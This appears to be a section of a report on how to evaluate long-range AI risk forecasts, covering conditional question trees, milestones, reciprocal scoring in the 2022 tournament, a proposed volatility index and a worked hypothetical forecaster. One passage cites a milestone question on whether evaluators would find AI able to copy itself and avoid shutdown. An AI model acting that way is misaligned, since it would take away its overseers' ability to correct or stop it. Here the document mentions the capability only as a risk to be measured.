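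A sound forecaster who learns more than her rivals should expect her forecast to move more before the outcome is known. The argument that better forecasts are less likely to change much during a campaign is therefore not true in general, though it holds when the alternative is a forecast that follows misleading polls.

### Saying in advance what would change a forecast

A forecaster has less freedom to manage how much her forecast changes if she has already said how far particular news would move it. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a procedure for getting forecasters to say this in advance. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters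 then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, give an example with usable numbers. A worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She gives some nearer event a 20% chance, and would lower the risk to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. An outsider can check at once that these numbers fit together:

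(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%.

They also imply how much she expects to move when the nearer question settles:

(0.2 × 0.188²) + (0.8 × 0.047²) = 0.0088,

which is about 5% of her uncertainty of 0.19. After settlement, the outsider compares her new forecast with the figure she gave for what actually happened. Comparing her movement with the average of 0.0088 would be a mistake. In four cases out of five the event doesn't happen and she should rise by only 4.7 points, a movement a quarter as large as the average.

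Other news will have arrived in the meantime, so a mismatch justifies asking for an explanation but doesn't prove a fault. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that their questions are probably correlated, and they did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. Researchers also don't know whether people revise as they say they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as their questions start to settle in 2030.

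### Milestones on the way

Nearer events can also test a forecaster's view of the world if they bear on the distant question. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) rated ways of validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest research priorities.

Good milestones are hard to find. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much a superforecaster could expect to learn from each question, as a percentage of what she would learn by being told whether the extinction happened. Among questions that settle by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, but the scores were still low. The best popular question scored 0.28%. Their best, on whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.55%. The most informative question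 of all (6.34%) was about large-scale deaths caused by AI, which would be a very late warning.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for milestones that would bring their forecasts closer together. The participants spent eight weeks debating and proposing questions. At the end, the median worried participant still put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether an organisation such as METR would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

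The martingale property helps explain why the gap persists. In the next table, a worried forecaster starts at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 19 points.

| Chance each gives the milestone | Result | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50% | Reached | 30% | 1.5% | 28.5 points |
| Both 50% | Not reached | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |
| Worried 80%, sceptic 20% | Reached | 22% | 4% | 18 points |
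| Worried 80%, sceptic 20% | Not reached | 12% | 0.25% | 11.75 points |

When both forecasters give the milestone a 50% chance, the gap between their forecasts may grow or shrink, but it still averages 19 points because neither expects their own forecast to change on average. A milestone can be expected to narrow the gap between two sound forecasters only if they disagree about how likely it is. An observer also needs that disagreement to learn whom to trust, because reaching a milestone to which both gave the same chance favours neither.

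Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity often expected the same near-term results while disagreeing strongly about the risks those results were supposed to predict. Many of the tournament's short-range questions were therefore little help in judging which group's long-range forecasts were better.

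Experts forecast some of the AI questions better than superforecasters did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had given an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that level, so someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the experts by almost four to one. On three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual result between two and three and a half times the probability that superforecasters had. The four ratios should not be multiplied together, which would give odds of about 65 to 1, because one unexpectedly fast trend could explain all four results.

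Forecasters who expected faster progress were not always more accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

A milestone can also stop being a good measure of progress before any model reaches it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. A model may then pass the test without having the ability the forecaster had in mind. The paper recommends tracking several indicators together and deciding in advance which results should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself.

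### Predicting other people's forecasts

Another way to get a quick score is to ask forecasters what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with good forecasting records into separate teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same. The score is available as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2100.

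The researchers tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for being close to the outcomes and another group prizes for being close to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group rewarded for outcomes, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges of possible values, the group rewarded for outcomes did slightly but significantly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

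Predicting the panel's forecasts worked almost as well as predicting the outcomes directly. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to be close to the outcomes, so they had a reason to forecast accurately. The panel has no such competition on a question about 2100.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. If three people win a prize only when their answers match, they can all write zero and do no work. The researchers show that this strategy no longer holds up if one person is known to work hard and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI timelines, where careful people disagree by decades. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers beforehand, so the organisers should keep team membership secret.

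Private information is a more serious problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing from using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with published articles but not with secrets. Kokotajlo's private information in December 2025 pointed to shorter timelines, and this method would have rewarded him for ignoring it. His forecast would have been steadier, but only because it left out relevant information.

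The 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, used the method on its long-range questions. It ran from June to October, and about half the participants were superforecasters and half experts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how they forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and revised once more after seeing other teams' arguments. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

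The table gives some of the AI results from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three tests of knowledge, programming and game-playing. The last column shows how much the standard deviation of the group's date estimates changed during the tournament.

| Group | Median date of advanced AI | Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | Change in spread |
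|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 20.5% | −38% |
| AI experts | 2046 | 46% | +35% |

The superforecasters drew closer together while the AI experts moved further apart, though only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second. Nobody ran the tournament without the rewards for predicting others' forecasts, so we can't tell whether the rewards or discussion caused the superforecasters to converge. The superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress over the next three years more than any other group, so their agreement was weak evidence that 2060 was right.

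Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They proposed trusting scores based on agreement only when they prove useful, for instance by reducing excessive volatility or by predicting events that can be checked. Reduced volatility is the weaker test, because people who copy the consensus also become less volatile.

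Hadshar's figures include a mistake that this kind of scoring would miss. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Someone who predicted both medians exactly would have earned a perfect score by repeating the error, but a simple consistency check would catch it.

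A forecaster who scores badly at predicting other people's opinions may also still be right about the outcome. For example, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

### A volatility index for AI forecasts

In 2026 Murray suggested a volatility index for AI forecasts, modelled on the stock market's VIX. The VIX uses the prices of options on the S&P 500 to estimate how much investors expect share prices to vary over the next 30 days. Because it measures expected rather than past variation, a record of past forecasts would not be enough to build an equivalent.

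The closest equivalent would need a market on a fixed question, such as whether a certain kind of AI will exist by 2040, and a second market on the first one's future price. One contract in the second market might pay $1 if the first market's price is above 60% next month, another if it is above 70%, and so on. Together, the prices of these contracts would imply an expected squared change in the first market's price. Few people are likely to trade such contracts. Gelman and colleagues note that even election markets are often thinly traded and may overreact to news. In 2020, election markets gave Biden a 50–60% chance of winning, while forecasting models gave him 70–90%.

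In a cheaper version, the organisers could ask each member of a panel every month for a forecast and for how much they expect it to change by the next month. The organisers would have to keep the same people, wording and deadline, and publish individual answers as well as the average. They would also have to measure noise by asking some people the same question twice within a few days, since random errors of 5 points in monthly answers would obscure the changes due to news.

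A high value on the index would mean that forecasters expect to learn a lot soon, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to wait before acting. But even a well-made index would not measure reliability directly. To judge the forecasters, one would have to compare how much they expected their forecasts to change with how much the forecasts then changed.

### Reading one forecast

Suppose the question is whether American or European regulators will approve, by the end of 2040, a drug discovered by a laboratory that AI runs without human scientists. Helen, a hypothetical forecaster, publishes a probability every January. In 2027, her forecast is 30%. She also gives a 25% chance that such a drug will enter final-stage trials by the end of 2029. If one does, she expects to raise her forecast to 54%, and if none does, she expects to lower it to 22%. These numbers are consistent because (0.25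 × 54%) + (0.75 × 22%) = 30%. She also expects other news to change her forecast by about 3 percentage points in a typical year.

| January | Approval by 2040 | Final-stage trial by end of 2029 | Main news in the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 25% | – |
| 2028 | 28% | 19% | None |
| 2029 | 35% | 40% | Two AI-run laboratories start mid-stage trials |
| 2030 | 50% | Reached | One of their drugs enters a final-stage trial |
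| 2031 | 49% | – | None |

Her movement over the four years is

0.02² + 0.07² + 0.15² + 0.01² = 0.028,

or 13% of her starting uncertainty of 0.21. The simplest test would reject a single stream that starts at 30% only if its movement reached 4.2, so her total tells us almost nothing. Her excess movement is 0.068, because her forecast went towards 50%, but in one stream that is no evidence of a fault either.

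The news is more helpful. Her two large revisions both followed relevant events, and she hardly moved in the quiet years. The rise to 35% in 2029 might look like an overreaction to trials that had only just begun. But by then she gave the milestone a 40% chance, and her original figures imply

(0.40 × 54%) + (0.60 × 22%) = 34.8%.

Anyone who thinks she overreacted therefore has to argue that the new trials did not justify raising the milestone's chance from 19% to 40%.

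When the milestone was reached, she moved her forecast to 50% instead of the 54% she had announced. Other news, at about 3 points a year, would typically shift her forecast by about 5 points over three years (3 × √3), so the 4-point difference is unremarkable. If she had stayed at 30% throughout, her forecast would have looked more stable, but she would have ignored an event that she had said would raise it by 24 points.

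A reader can conclude that Helen follows the subject and revises roughly as she said she would, and can expect another large change when the trial ends. This doesn't show that 49% is right. Helen gave the milestone only a 25% chance and it happened, but one outcome is too little to judge her by. Most of her present forecast depends on the 54% she attached to a drug in final-stage trials. A reader can check that figure before 2040 by looking up how often drugs that reach this stage win approval.
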